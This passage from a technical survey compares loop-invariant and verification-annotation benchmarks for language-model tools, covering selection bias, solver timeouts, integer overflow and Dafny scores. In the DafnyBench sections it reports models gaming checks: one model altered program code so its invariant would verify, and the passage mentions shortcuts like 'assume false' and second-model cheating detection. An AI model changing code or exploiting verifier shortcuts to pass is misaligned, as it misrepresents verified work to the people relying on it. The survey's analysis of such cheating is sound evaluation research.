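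Pinto and colleagues call an instance hard if UAutomizer takes more than 15 seconds, half of InvBench's threshold. This makes 239 instances easy and 123 hard, and they score models only on the hard ones. The share of hard cases fell from a half to a third, which is odd because a lower threshold should make more cases count as hard. Either many programs ran faster on the new machine, or the easy programs have more loops and so produced more instances.

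UAutomizer also timed out after 600 seconds on 20 of the 123 hard instances, although InvBench admitted only programs that UAutomizer had solved within that time. Differences in hardware, memory limit or version could explain this, since they affect which programs a baseline can solve before the timeout.

### The sets side by side

| Set | Size | Average lines | Several loops | Several functions | Arrays or pointers |
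|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopy, scalar | 469 | 27 | no | no | no |
| Loopy, arrays | 169 | not reported | yes, 4.4 on average | no | yes |
| LEMUR, hard | 47 | 23 | in at least 13 | few | few |
| InvBench | 226 | 51 (easy), 62 (hard) | yes | yes | yes |
| Quokka | 866 | 52 | yes | yes | yes |
| WONDA | 362 from 219 programs | as InvBench | yes | yes | yes |

Program length is a poor guide to difficulty. UAutomizer solves almost none of the LEMUR programs, which average 23 lines, but all of the hard InvBench programs, which average 62.

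### How the selection rule fixes the result

Kamath's 2024 paper reports how many of the 638 programs Loopy solved with GPT-4, how many UAutomizer solved in 300 seconds, and how many at least one of them solved. That is enough to work out how the two would compare under different selection rules:

| Programs selected | Number | Loopy | UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 638 | 525 (82%) | 442 (69%) |
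| Without arrays or pointers | 469 | 398 (85%) | 430 (92%) |
| With arrays or pointers | 169 | 127 (75%) | 12 (7%) |
| Those UAutomizer solves | 442 | 378 (86%) | 442 (100%) |
| Those UAutomizer fails on | 196 | 147 (75%) | 0 |
| Those Loopy fails on | 113 | 0 | 64 (57%) |

The tools and their answers are the same in every row. Loopy leads by 13 percentage points on the 638 programs and trails by 7 on the 469, so a paper that cites only one set leaves out the opposite result.

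InvBench and Quokka correspond to the fourth row. UAutomizer scores 100% there by construction, so a model can at best reach the same answers sooner. The rule excludes 147 programs that only Loopy solved, 116 of which have arrays or pointers. InvBench includes programs with arrays and pointers, but only those that UAutomizer can solve. If UAutomizer's results on Kamath's array programs are typical, the rule excludes most of the cases where a model would help.

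LEMUR's hard set corresponds to the fifth row, which includes only programs that UAutomizer fails to solve. Every program that the other tool solves therefore looks like a gain, and the 147 to 0 result looks like a decisive win. Selecting the programs that Loopy fails on instead gives UAutomizer an equally lopsided lead of 64 to 0.

The time limit matters as well when the baseline solves everything eventually. These are the results that Wei and colleagues report for the 113 hard InvBench programs, with a last column for the number still open to improvement:

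| Time limit | UAutomizer | LEMUR | Loopy | LaM4Inv | Not yet solved by UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 113 |
| 100 s | 73 | 71 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 300 s | 95 | 73 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 600 s | 113 | 73 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The selection rule determines UAutomizer's scores in the first and last rows. A program is in this group only if UAutomizer took more than 30 seconds and at most 600 to solve it, so UAutomizer had to score 0 at 10 seconds and 113 at 600. Wei and colleagues take LEMUR's lead at 10 seconds as a sign that it can speed up the verification of some programs. That is fair, since LEMUR solved 32 programs within 10 seconds and UAutomizer needed more than 30 for each. But any tool that solved a single program would also have led at that point. On the easy programs, with a 30-second limit, LEMUR solved 55 and UAutomizer solved all 113.

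Wei and colleagues tested whether LEMUR's advantage on programs that UAutomizer fails to solve came from the choice of those 47 programs. They drew a new random sample of 50 programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve in 600 seconds, and LEMUR solved 12 of them (24%) in the same time. When they reran LEMUR on its own 47 programs, it solved 19 (40%). The advantage is real but smaller on programs that LEMUR's developers did not choose.

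A gain of this kind looks smaller on a complete collection. Suppose UAutomizer solves 900 of 1,000 tasks and LEMUR then solves 24 of the other 100. Those 24 proofs raise the score from 0% to 24% on the 100 tasks, but from 90% to 92.4% on the full collection.

### What happens away from the home suite

LaM4Inv did worst outside its own benchmark suite. In the rerun by Wei and colleagues, it solved 299 of the 316 programs in that suite but none of InvBench's 113 easy or 113 hard programs.

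They concluded from a manual investigation that LaM4Inv fails on some programs outside its own suite because it needs preprocessing or manual annotations that nobody has documented. The public repository has no scripts for this step, and LaM4Inv's developers had not answered their enquiry. One likely obstacle is that LaM4Inv's suite provides matching SMT files with each C program, while SV-COMP does not.

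The zero is therefore weak evidence about which invariants LaM4Inv can find. The tool solved 414 of the 460 single-loop programs in Li and colleagues' suite, so it can handle unfamiliar programs in a form it accepts. It may well also struggle with multiple loops, functions and pointers, but the zero does not show this because the tool could not process the programs.

LaM4Inv's score on its own benchmark is also weak evidence of how it would perform on harder programs. UAutomizer solved 299 of the 316 programs within 10 seconds and no more within 600, so none of those 299 would qualify for InvBench's hard group. The remaining 17 seem to be a different kind of problem, and some may be among the invalid programs that Ryan and colleagues reported in Code2Inv.

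Loopy also solved none of the easy programs, probably because of the 30-second limit. It asks the model for several answers and then checks combinations of them, so it has little chance of solving a program in that time. On the 469 programs in its own test set, it solved none in 10 seconds, 133 in 100 seconds and 403 in 600 seconds. On the hard programs, its score was still rising when time ran out, from 18 at 300 seconds to 50 at 600 seconds.

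In the same rerun, UAutomizer solved 411 of Loopy's 469 programs within 300 seconds, while Kamath and colleagues had reported 430 with the same nominal limit. That difference of 19 is larger than the gap between the two tools' final totals in the rerun, which were 413 for UAutomizer and 403 for Loopy. A different release or different settings, such as the assumed width of integers, could explain the difference.

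LEMUR is the only one of the three that did better on another test set than on its own. It solved 73 of the 113 hard programs (65%) and 19 of its own 47 (40%). The higher rate is less impressive than it sounds because UAutomizer, which LEMUR uses as its verifier here, can solve all of the 113 and none of the 47.

Two of LEMUR's scores are also hard to reconcile with its published procedure. LEMUR first runs the verifier alone, by default for up to 30 seconds. With UAutomizer as the verifier, this first call should solve nearly all the easy programs, but LEMUR solved only 55. On the hard programs, the first call should run for the full 30 seconds without an answer, but LEMUR solved 32 of them within 10 seconds. Both results would make sense if the rerun skipped the first call and went straight to the model. Wei and colleagues also found execution failures in LEMUR's logs, which could explain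 some of the unsolved easy programs but not the hard programs solved within 10 seconds.

On the larger Quokka suite, LEMUR failed on 353 tasks that Quokka solved, and 129 of these (36.5%) have several loops. Wei and colleagues suggest that several loops give LEMUR too many places to try an invariant, whereas Quokka makes the model choose one. The 36.5% figure supports this only if programs with several loops make up a smaller share of the whole suite.

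## Nonlinear arithmetic collections

An invariant is nonlinear if it multiplies variables together or raises them to powers, as in x = n³. Researchers test these invariants separately because many tools can only express linear formulas, and a mixed score would hide this limitation. Another reason is that nonlinear invariants are harder to check reliably. SMT solvers can decide linear formulas over the integers, but no algorithm can decide all nonlinear ones, so a benchmark may record a correct answer as a failure.

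### A loop that computes cubes

A program can need a nonlinear invariant even if its loop never multiplies anything. This one computes a³ by repeated addition:

```
n = 0; x = 0; y = 1; z = 6;
while (n != a) {
    n = n + 1;
    x = x + y;
    y = y + z;
    z = z + 6;
}
assert(x == a*a*a);
```

*Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)* (Yao, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) gives three equations for a loop that computes cubes by addition. After n passes, z = 6n + 6, y = 3n² + 3n + 1 and x = n³. The first holds because z starts at 6 and gains 6 on each pass. The variable y starts at 1 and adds up the earlier values of z, which gives 1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + n) = 3n² + 3n + 1. This equals (n + 1)³ − n³, so adding y to x takes x from n³ to (n + 1)³.

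The equations hold on entry, where n = 0, x = 0, y = 1 and z = 6. One pass through the body preserves them:

- x + y = n³ + 3n² + 3n + 1 = (n + 1)³
- y + z = 3n² + 9n + 7 = 3(n + 1)² + 3(n + 1) + 1
- z + 6 = 6n + 12 = 6(n + 1) + 6

At exit n = a, so x = a³.

A model could guess x = n³ from the assertion, but that equation is not inductive by itself. The state n = 0, x = 0, y = 5 satisfies it, but the next pass gives n = 1 and x = 5, which violates the equation. The proof also needs the equations for y and z, and neither appears in the program. With four variables, a linear equation has five possible terms, counting the constant. A degree-three polynomial has 35 possible terms, and the invariant uses seven of them.

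### The older suite of 27 programs

Yao and colleagues tested their method on NLA, a suite they trace to a 2012 paper by Nguyen and others. Its home page, *DigBench / NLA*, lists textbook algorithms for division, square and cube roots, greatest common divisors, factorisation and geometric series. In the version with 27 programs, 18 have invariants of degree two, six have invariants of degree three, and one each has an invariant of degree four, five and six. The degree-four program stores the sum 1³ + 2³ + … + y³ in x, and its invariant includes 4x = y⁴ + 2y³ + y². Programs have three to 13 variables, and some have loops nested three deep.

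LoopInvGen and the Code2Inv network had succeeded on linear programs, but when Yao and colleagues ran them on nine of the simpler nonlinear programs, neither solved any within an hour.

Their own tool, G-CLN, extends CLN2INV by learning which clauses to keep, so it needs no template for the formula's structure. It solved 26 of the 27 programs, in 53 seconds on average. It failed on knuth, a factorisation program with 165 possible terms.

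*SymInfer* (2019) reports a score of 21 on the same suite for its own method, and Yao and colleagues report 23 for another earlier tool, NumInv. These two scores and Yao and colleagues' own 26 were checked in different ways. Z3 has no built-in greatest common divisor, so Yao and colleagues checked four of their 26 answers by hand. NumInv used a different checking tool and, by their account, accepted a candidate if that tool ran out of time. This may be why NumInv scored higher than SymInfer, even though *SymInfer* claims better results than NumInv.

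### The 50-program suite

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Clause2Inv*, assembled the suite that papers on language models now use. They took 30 programs from the evaluation of LIPuS, a 2023 tool based on reinforcement learning, and wrote 20 more, mainly from SV-COMP 2024 material. Some of NLA's algorithms may be among them, since SV-COMP's `nla-digbench` directory draws on that suite. Unlike the older suite, this one has a single loop per program. Cao and colleagues do not list the degrees of the invariants, but the example they discuss has degree two. It is Bresenham's algorithm, which draws a line on a grid of pixels. Here is an equivalent, shorter version, with X ≥ Y > 0:

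```
x = 0; y = 0; v = 2*Y - X;
while (x <= X) {
    x = x + 1;
    if (v >= 0) { y = y + 1; v = v - 2*X; }
    v = v + 2*Y;
}
assert(v == 2*Y*(x + 1) - X - 2*y*(x - 1));
```

The central equation is v = 2Y − X + 2Yx − 2Xy, and every loop iteration preserves it, whether or not v is negative. Substituting it into the assertion leaves 2y(X + 1 − x) = 0, which is true if x = X + 1. The loop condition only guarantees that x is at least X + 1 at exit, so the invariant also needs the bound x ≤ X + 1, which completes the proof.

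Clause2Inv found the equation but not the simple bound. Instead, it used y ≥ 0 and a longer inequality that becomes 2y(X + 1 − x) ≥ 0 after the same substitution. Together, these also work because they imply that either y is 0 or x is at most X + 1.

The table combines results from Cao and colleagues with those Fan and colleagues published in July 2026 for their tool LimICE. Every tool had 600 seconds per program.

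| Tool | Tested by | 30 from LIPuS | 20 added | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-CLN | Cao and colleagues | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| LIPuS | Cao and colleagues | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| SymInfer | Cao and colleagues | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Clause2Inv with GPT-4o mini | Cao and colleagues | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| ICE-DT-Interval | Fan and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| LIPuS | Fan and colleagues | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| LaM4Inv with DeepSeek V3.2 | Fan and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 31 |
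| Clause2Inv with DeepSeek V3.2 | Fan and colleagues | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| LimICE with DeepSeek V3.2 | Fan and colleagues | 29 | 18 | 47 |

LIPuS solved most of the programs from its own evaluation but none of the 20 new ones, and Cao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their comparison with SymInfer is looser than the others because SymInfer does not use an SMT solver to check its results against the three Hoare conditions.

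The 16 programs that ICE-DT-Interval solved are more surprising, because the tool uses no language model and, according to Fan and colleagues, can only build formulas from linear comparisons. If so, 16 of the 50 programs, including half of the 20 new ones, have a linear invariant that proves the assertion. A program can involve multiplication without needing a nonlinear invariant, so the suite tests nonlinear invariants somewhat less than its name suggests.

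Clause2Inv's score fell from 44 to 38 between the two papers. The papers used different models, and their suites were not exactly the same because Fan and colleagues had corrected errors in the programs.

Cao and colleagues found six unsolvable Code2Inv programs in addition to the nine that Ryan and colleagues had reported, and they corrected the programs to match the original SMT files. These corrections explain how Clause2Inv could solve 312 of the 316 linear programs. Bharti and colleagues probably scored 133 out of 133 because they checked candidates against SMT files.

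### What the scores say about methods and models

LimICE's advantage comes largely from building the invariant out of the model's suggestions one statement at a time. It keeps a statement if it is inductive given those already proved. In the cube loop, for example, z = 6n + 6 is inductive alone, the equation for y is inductive once z is known, and x = n³ is inductive once y is known. Clause2Inv, by contrast, has to assemble a complete invariant before the solver accepts anything.

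Fan and colleagues tested this by giving both methods the same ten rounds of output from DeepSeek. The incremental method solved 46 of the 50 programs on average, and Clause2Inv's method solved 36. The whole ten-program gap therefore comes from the software around the model.

In their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues also ran LORIS, Clause2Inv and LaM4Inv on this suite. They used the same five models as on their larger suite and again counted a program as solved if any of five runs succeeded.

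| Model | LORIS | Clause2Inv | LaM4Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 42 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44 | 42 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 47 | 46 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 43 | 29 |

The methods' results differ much more on the nonlinear programs than on the linear suite. With GPT-4.1, the methods solved between 89% and 97% of the 460 mostly linear programs, but between 50% and 90% of the 50 nonlinear ones. Almost all of the extra spread comes from LaM4Inv. Fan and colleagues suggest that its way of filtering the model's answers works less well on nonlinear problems.

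LaM4Inv's deficit is too large to attribute to chance. Its smallest gap to Clause2Inv is 13 programs, with GPT-4.1 mini. Even if LaM4Inv solved all eight programs that Clause2Inv missed, Clause2Inv would have solved 21 that LaM4Inv missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in forty.

LORIS's lead over Clause2Inv is much less certain because it is never more than four programs. Even if LORIS solved everything Clause2Inv solved and four more programs, a split that uneven would occur one time in eight between equally good methods. The lead would have to be at least six programs to meet the usual 5% significance standard. LORIS leads with all five models, but this is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be because the programs are the same each time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LORIS leads by four programs but has only one more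 successful run out of 250 (198 against 197).

The suite also gives little evidence about which of these five models is best. LaM4Inv did worse with GPT-4.1 than with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and LORIS's scores differ by only three programs. A much weaker model does score clearly lower. When Fan and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LimICE dropped from 47 to 32 solved programs on the nonlinear suite, but only from 349 to 326 on their 367 linear programs. LimICE falls back on a search method that doesn't use a language model, which solved 39 of the linear programs in the Qwen run but none of the nonlinear ones.

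LORIS and LimICE both solve 47 of the 50 programs with models from 2025, so a stronger model can solve at most three more.

### When the solver gives no answer

A solver can accept a candidate invariant, refute it with a counterexample, or fail to decide in the time allowed. For nonlinear integer arithmetic, no solver can always avoid the third outcome. Deciding every nonlinear verification condition would require deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this.

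In practice, some conditions are much easier to check than others. For the cube loop, a solver can substitute the new values, expand the polynomials and check that the terms cancel. Inequalities between products are harder because the solver has to reason about signs. The two invariants for Bresenham's algorithm prove the same assertion, but the one with x ≤ X + 1 requires a simple substitution at exit, while Clause2Inv's requires a case distinction on a product. Both are correct, but a solver with a short time limit could well accept the first and time out on the second.

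Li and colleagues gave Frama-C five seconds per verification condition and limited the whole run to 600 seconds. Frama-C tells LORIS only whether a check succeeded or failed, so a correct candidate that needs six seconds looks the same as a wrong one. LORIS then prompts the model to repair the candidate, and the model may replace a correct invariant with an incorrect one. A longer limit per condition could therefore raise the score without any change to the model, but it could also lower the score because slow checks would leave less time for new candidates.

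Counting timeouts as failures underestimates how many correct invariants a model writes, but every program counted as solved has a proof. Accepting candidates whose checks time out, as NumInv did, can count false candidates as correct.

The solver also influences which programs a benchmark includes. Cao and colleagues call solvers a bottleneck on nonlinear problems and say that researchers often limit how deeply multiplications are nested and avoid powers with a variable exponent. Clause2Inv can generate candidates that contain such powers, but solvers have difficulty checking them. Sometimes an extra variable avoids the problem. If x holds 1 + z + … + zᵏ⁻¹ and y holds zᵏ, the invariant x(z − 1) = y − 1 describes the sum without an exponent. If the program has no such variable, a model may analyze the loop correctly and still be unable to express the invariant in a form that the solver can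 check.

### Mathematical and machine integers

Whether a candidate invariant is accepted can also depend on how the checker models integers. This especially affects nonlinear programs because products grow quickly. For example, the smallest cube that overflows an unsigned 32-bit variable is 1,626³.

Unsigned 32-bit variables wrap around, so a result of 2³² becomes 0. Equations often still hold despite this. The proof of x = n³ for the cube loop uses only addition and multiplication, so it remains valid if every operation on both sides of the equation wraps. But if the checker evaluates n³ exactly while x wraps, the equation fails at n = 1,626.

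Inequalities can hide a real error. Yao and colleagues use this program to find the integer square root of n:

```
a = 0; s = 1; t = 1;
while (s <= n) { a = a + 1; t = t + 2; s = s + t; }
```

The invariant is a² ≤ n, t = 2a + 1 and s = (a + 1)². Let n be 65,535², which fits in 32 bits. After 65,535 passes, a has the right value and the loop should stop. But s should be 65,536², which is 2³², so it wraps to 0. Since 0 ≤ n, the loop continues and a becomes too large.

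| Program variables | Arithmetic in the invariant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical integers | exact | accept |
| Unsigned 32-bit | exact | reject |
| Unsigned 32-bit | unsigned 32-bit | accept |

In the last row, the checker accepts the invariant even though the program can return the wrong root. After the extra pass, a² also wraps to 0, so a² ≤ n is still true in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof is valid, but it no longer establishes what a reader would expect.

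Signed variables add another complication because C leaves signed overflow undefined. A strict verifier would require a proof that overflow never happens, which for the cube loop with 32-bit variables means a bound such as 0 ≤ a ≤ 1,290. Every condition in fixed-width arithmetic is decidable in principle because there are finitely many values, but 32-bit multiplication is hard for solvers and can also cause timeouts.

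We don't know how much this affects published scores, because Cao, Li, Fan and their colleagues do not compare results under the two interpretations. The closest evidence is that a few of LORIS's failures on the larger suite stem from limitations in Frama-C, including its handling of casts to unsigned integers.

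## Benchmarks with arrays, linked data structures and full program annotation

Most of the programs described so far store their data in a few integer variables, though suites such as Quokka also include array and pointer programs. Ordinary software also uses arrays, linked lists and trees, and usually has more than one loop. UAutomizer solved few of Kamath's array and pointer programs, so a language model could contribute more on programs of this kind. But their invariants are longer, and many verifiers also need other annotations.

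### Arrays and several loops

This program fills an array with ones and adds them up, for any n ≥ 0:

```
i = 0;
while (i < n) { a[i] = 1; i = i + 1; }
s = 0; j = 0;
while (j < n) { s = s + a[j]; j = j + 1; }
assert(s == n);
```

The assertion mentions only s and n, but the proof depends on what the array contains. Since n can be any size, a formula that names a fixed number of elements is not enough. The invariants need a quantifier, "for every":

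- First loop: i ≥ 0, and a[k] = 1 for every k with 0 ≤ k < i.
- Second loop: 0 ≤ j ≤ n, s = j, and a[k] = 1 for every k with 0 ≤ k < n.

The first invariant holds on entry because no k satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0. Each pass sets one more element to 1, and the range covers the whole array at exit. In the second loop, each pass adds 1 to both s and j, so they are still equal when j reaches n.

The two invariants have to fit together. Suppose a model writes only 0 ≤ i ≤ n for the first loop. That is true and inductive, but the second invariant then fails its entry check, because nothing establishes that the elements are 1. The second loop also has to restate this fact even though it never changes the array, since the Hoare rule carries only the invariant into the loop. (Some verifiers keep facts about unmodified data automatically.)

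Other programs need invariants with "there is" instead of "for every". For example, the invariant for a loop that finds the largest element has to include that some element seen so far equals the current maximum. Both kinds of quantifier make checking less predictable, because the solver has to choose which values of k to try and may time out on a correct invariant.

### Java programs with up to twelve loops

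*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) introduces a suite of 150 Java methods that includes arrays and multiple loops. Each method has a precondition and a postcondition. The model supplies the loop invariants, and OpenJML, a verifier for Java, checks them.

| Programs | Number |
|---|---|
| Code2Inv programs translated into Java | 62 |
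| One loop over arrays, "for every" invariants | 35 |
| Array programs from the previous row, split into several loops | 21 |
| Programs from the first two rows with irrelevant code or misleading names | 15 |
| One loop with random branching | 10 |
| One loop over arrays, "there is" invariants | 5 |
| Array reversal and array equality | 2 |

Only 21 of the 150 have more than one loop, and 36 are rewritten versions of other programs in the suite. King and colleagues therefore added a harder set of ten programs with two to 12 loops each. (They give the average as seven, but the loop counts they list add up to 60, which makes it six.)

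The tool, NeuroInv, works backwards from the postcondition. For each piece of code, it prompts the model for the weakest precondition, the most general condition that guarantees the desired result afterwards. The last loop's invariant then becomes the target for the code before it. In the array program above, this would make "every element is 1" the first loop's goal. The model checks its own invariants and can refine each one up to five times. OpenJML then checks the whole program, with up to five rounds of repair.

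All the scores are averages over five runs with OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model:

| Method | 150 programs | 10 hard programs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, one answer | 66.4% | 14% |
| SpecGen | 28.5% | not run |
| NeuroInv without OpenJML's feedback | 84.7% | 40% |
| NeuroInv | 99.5% | 62% |

SpecGen's low score of 28.5% is a poor measure of its invariants. The tool is designed to write complete specifications, and it changed the precondition or postcondition in about 68% of the programs. King and colleagues counted all of these as failures. SpecGen passed about nine in ten of the remaining programs.

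The 62% on the hard set is also difficult to interpret. In 94% of NeuroInv's failures there, the model rejected its own candidates until it ran out of refinements, so OpenJML never checked the program. Some of the rejected invariants may have been correct.

### Linked structures and LIG-MM

Pointers cause a different problem, because the proof has to describe how pieces of memory connect. The standard example reverses a linked list that starts at p:

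```
w = 0; v = p;
while (v != 0) {
    t = v->tail;  v->tail = w;
    w = v;        v = t;
}
```

Separation logic, developed in the early 2000s, extends ordinary logic with statements about memory. The formula P * Q means that memory splits into two parts with no address in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q.

If listrep(x) means that a properly terminated list starts at x, a short invariant for the loop is listrep(w) * listrep(v). At first w is the empty list and v is the whole input. Each pass moves one node from the front of v to the front of w, and at exit v is empty. The * is essential because overwriting `v->tail` might damage the list at w if the two lists could share a node.

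Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation*, use this program to introduce LIG-MM, a benchmark of 312 C programs presented at NeurIPS in 2024. Their longer invariant treats the state before the first pass as a separate case and also records that p is the last node of the reversed part. Both invariants are enough to prove that w ends up as a well-formed list, but neither constrains the values in the list or their order. LIG-MM tests properties like well-formedness, which concern the shape and safety of memory.

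All the programs use linked lists, trees or hash tables. Of these, 187 come from coursework, 27 from SV-COMP, and 15 from the evaluation of an earlier tool called SLING. The other 83 come from the Linux kernel, the GNU C library, and the small operating systems LiteOS and Zephyr.

Liu and colleagues check an answer against the three Hoare conditions by combining a solver with symbolic execution, which runs code on formulas instead of concrete values.

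In one attempt, GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the programs, SLING 12.8%, and Liu and colleagues' own system, LLM-SE, 38.8%. With eight attempts, the scores rose to 17.7%, 21.8% and 43.0%. AutoSpec, which its developers designed for numeric programs, solved none. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are several generations newer.

LLM-SE leads even though its language model has only 350 million parameters. It executes the loop symbolically several times, and the model then looks for the pattern in the resulting formulas. Liu and colleagues had trained the model on 200,000 synthetic examples that use the benchmark's list and tree definitions, while GPT-4 was given those definitions only in its prompt. Training on this notation probably explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also checked the other tools' badly formatted answers by hand, which raised those tools' scores.

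More recent results also suggest that notation is a large part of the difficulty. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic. The overall success rate was 31.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The researchers repaired a sample of 50 failed functions by hand and attributed 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of such verifiers, including syntax and the handling of memory, and few to faulty general reasoning.

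Only 39 of the 303 functions contain loops, and even in those the invariant is a small part of the annotation. One function, which appends a node to a list, has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotation, only three of which are the invariant. The rest define what a list is, tell VeriFast when to expand or fold up that definition, and prove a lemma (an auxiliary fact) about joining two list segments.

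### Tests of full annotation

Several larger benchmarks likewise treat invariants as one kind of annotation among several. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) contains 782 Dafny programs, mostly from GitHub. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) prepared 110 Dafny programs for *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write verified code from a formal specification. *VeriContest* (2026) uses competitive-programming problems in Rust, with Verus as the verifier.

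| Test | What the model has to restore or write | What it must not change |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | all assertions and loop invariants, with no marks to show where they were | preconditions and postconditions |
| 110-program set | preconditions, postconditions, invariants, lemmas, helper definitions and helper assertions | code and test assertions |
| Vericoding | the code and its proof | the specification |
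| VeriContest, proof task | invariants, assertions, termination arguments and calls to lemmas | code and specification |

The Dafny tests also reject shortcuts such as `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept anything that follows.

### DafnyBench and what its scores include

Dafny can verify 26.9% of the DafnyBench programs with no annotations restored, so a model would get that score by returning every file unchanged. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) report in *DafnyPro* that only 600 of the 782 programs contain loops, so the other 182 have no loop invariants to find.

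The last column below excludes the programs that Dafny verifies by itself, assuming that every system passed them and that newer releases of Dafny verify no additional programs unaided. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents the system of the same name, which is built around repeated verifier feedback.

| Date | System | All programs | Programs that need annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
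| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 85% |
| January 2026 | DafnyPro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 81% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny with GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 85% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 90% |

Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 points over the best earlier result, which they take to be DafnyPro's. Their lead is 3.5 points over the 89.2% that Bursuc and colleagues had already reported for Claude Opus 4.1. Bursuc and colleagues' headline figure of 96% counts a program as solved if any of several models solved it.

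A correct and sufficient invariant can still fail this test. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a loop counts how often a value occurs in an array, and the invariant states that the counter is correct for the first `i` elements. When the loop exits, `i` equals the array's length, so the counter is correct for the slice `a[..a.Length]`. The postcondition refers to the whole array, `a[..]`, which is the same sequence, but Dafny does not recognize this until the program asserts that the two are equal. If the model omits that assertion, it gets no credit for the invariant.

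DafnyPro gives the model eight general hints of this kind, written by an expert. They raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.0 points. DafnyPro also removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove inductive, which adds 3.2 points. This is the part of DafnyPro that deals with invariants directly.

Scores can also depend on whether models are allowed to change the program. Models usually return the whole file, and Banerjee and colleagues show one that replaced `b := a+1` with `b := a`, which makes its invariant a ≤ b ≤ n easier to establish on entry. DafnyBench's success criteria mention only preconditions and postconditions. DafnyPro strips the annotations from each answer and rejects the answer if the remaining code differs from the original. AxDafny automatically checks the preconditions and postconditions and searches for known shortcuts, but relies on a second language model to detect other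 cheating. Its higher score could therefore include a few answers that DafnyPro would have rejected, although Breen and colleagues report no such cases.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that 70 of the 782 files did not compile, because the script that removed the annotations had damaged them. That leaves 712 intact programs, or 91%. AxDafny verified 725, so either Gemini repaired at least 13 damaged files or Breen and colleagues used corrected versions.

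Letting a model write lemmas also changes the result. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 add its own, its score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%, or about 24 more programs. A cleaner test of invariant writing would delete only the invariants, keep every assertion and lemma, and exclude programs that Dafny verifies unaided.

### When the model also writes the specification

The 110-program set leaves the most for the model to write. Faria and colleagues keep only the code, comments that describe its purpose, and test assertions. The model has to write the postcondition, which determines how strong the invariants must be.

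A linear search might return a position of the value, or −1 if the value is absent. If the postcondition only requires any non-negative result to be a position of the value, the loop needs no invariant about the elements it has already passed. Proving that −1 means the value is absent requires an invariant that the value does not occur among the first i elements. The test assertions guard against the weaker postcondition because Dafny checks them using only the specification, so an assertion that the result is 1 fails if the postcondition still allows −1.

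This safeguard seems to work well. Faria and colleagues found that 106 of the 110 generated specifications were logically equivalent to their own. They also examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, and in seven of them the code verified but the postcondition was too weak for the tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, running in parallel, solved 108 of the 110 programs (98.2%) within eight attempts and 47.3% on the first. Eighty-five of the programs come from a public set of simple programming problems, and ten are new, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data.

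The failures depend more on proof helpers (the extra lemmas and assertions) than on ordinary annotations. Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 14 model configurations. With the other counts held fixed, each additional helper in the reference solution is associated with 44% lower odds of success, and each additional line of annotation with about 5% lower odds. The reference solutions for the two unsolved programs, fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, use four and ten lemmas respectively.

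### When the model also writes the code

In vericoding, the model chooses the code, so it can avoid invariants by writing code without a loop. Breen and colleagues illustrate Dafny with a method that adds the numbers from 0 to n and has the postcondition s = n(n + 1)/2. If the loop is fixed, the proof needs the invariants 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = i(i + 1)/2. A vericoding model could instead write `s := n * (n + 1) / 2`, which satisfies the same postcondition.

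Bursuc and colleagues let a model make the proof easier by changing its implementation between attempts, but having to write the code still seems to make the task harder overall. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of the vericoding tasks derived from DafnyBench, compared with 89.2% of the original DafnyBench programs. The two sets are not identical, so the comparison is rough.

The benchmark has 10,868 usable tasks in three languages. Its headline results again combine several models:

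| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Some of the successfully solved tasks were easier than intended. In a manual inspection of successful answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from the original language.

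### Verified Rust in late 2026

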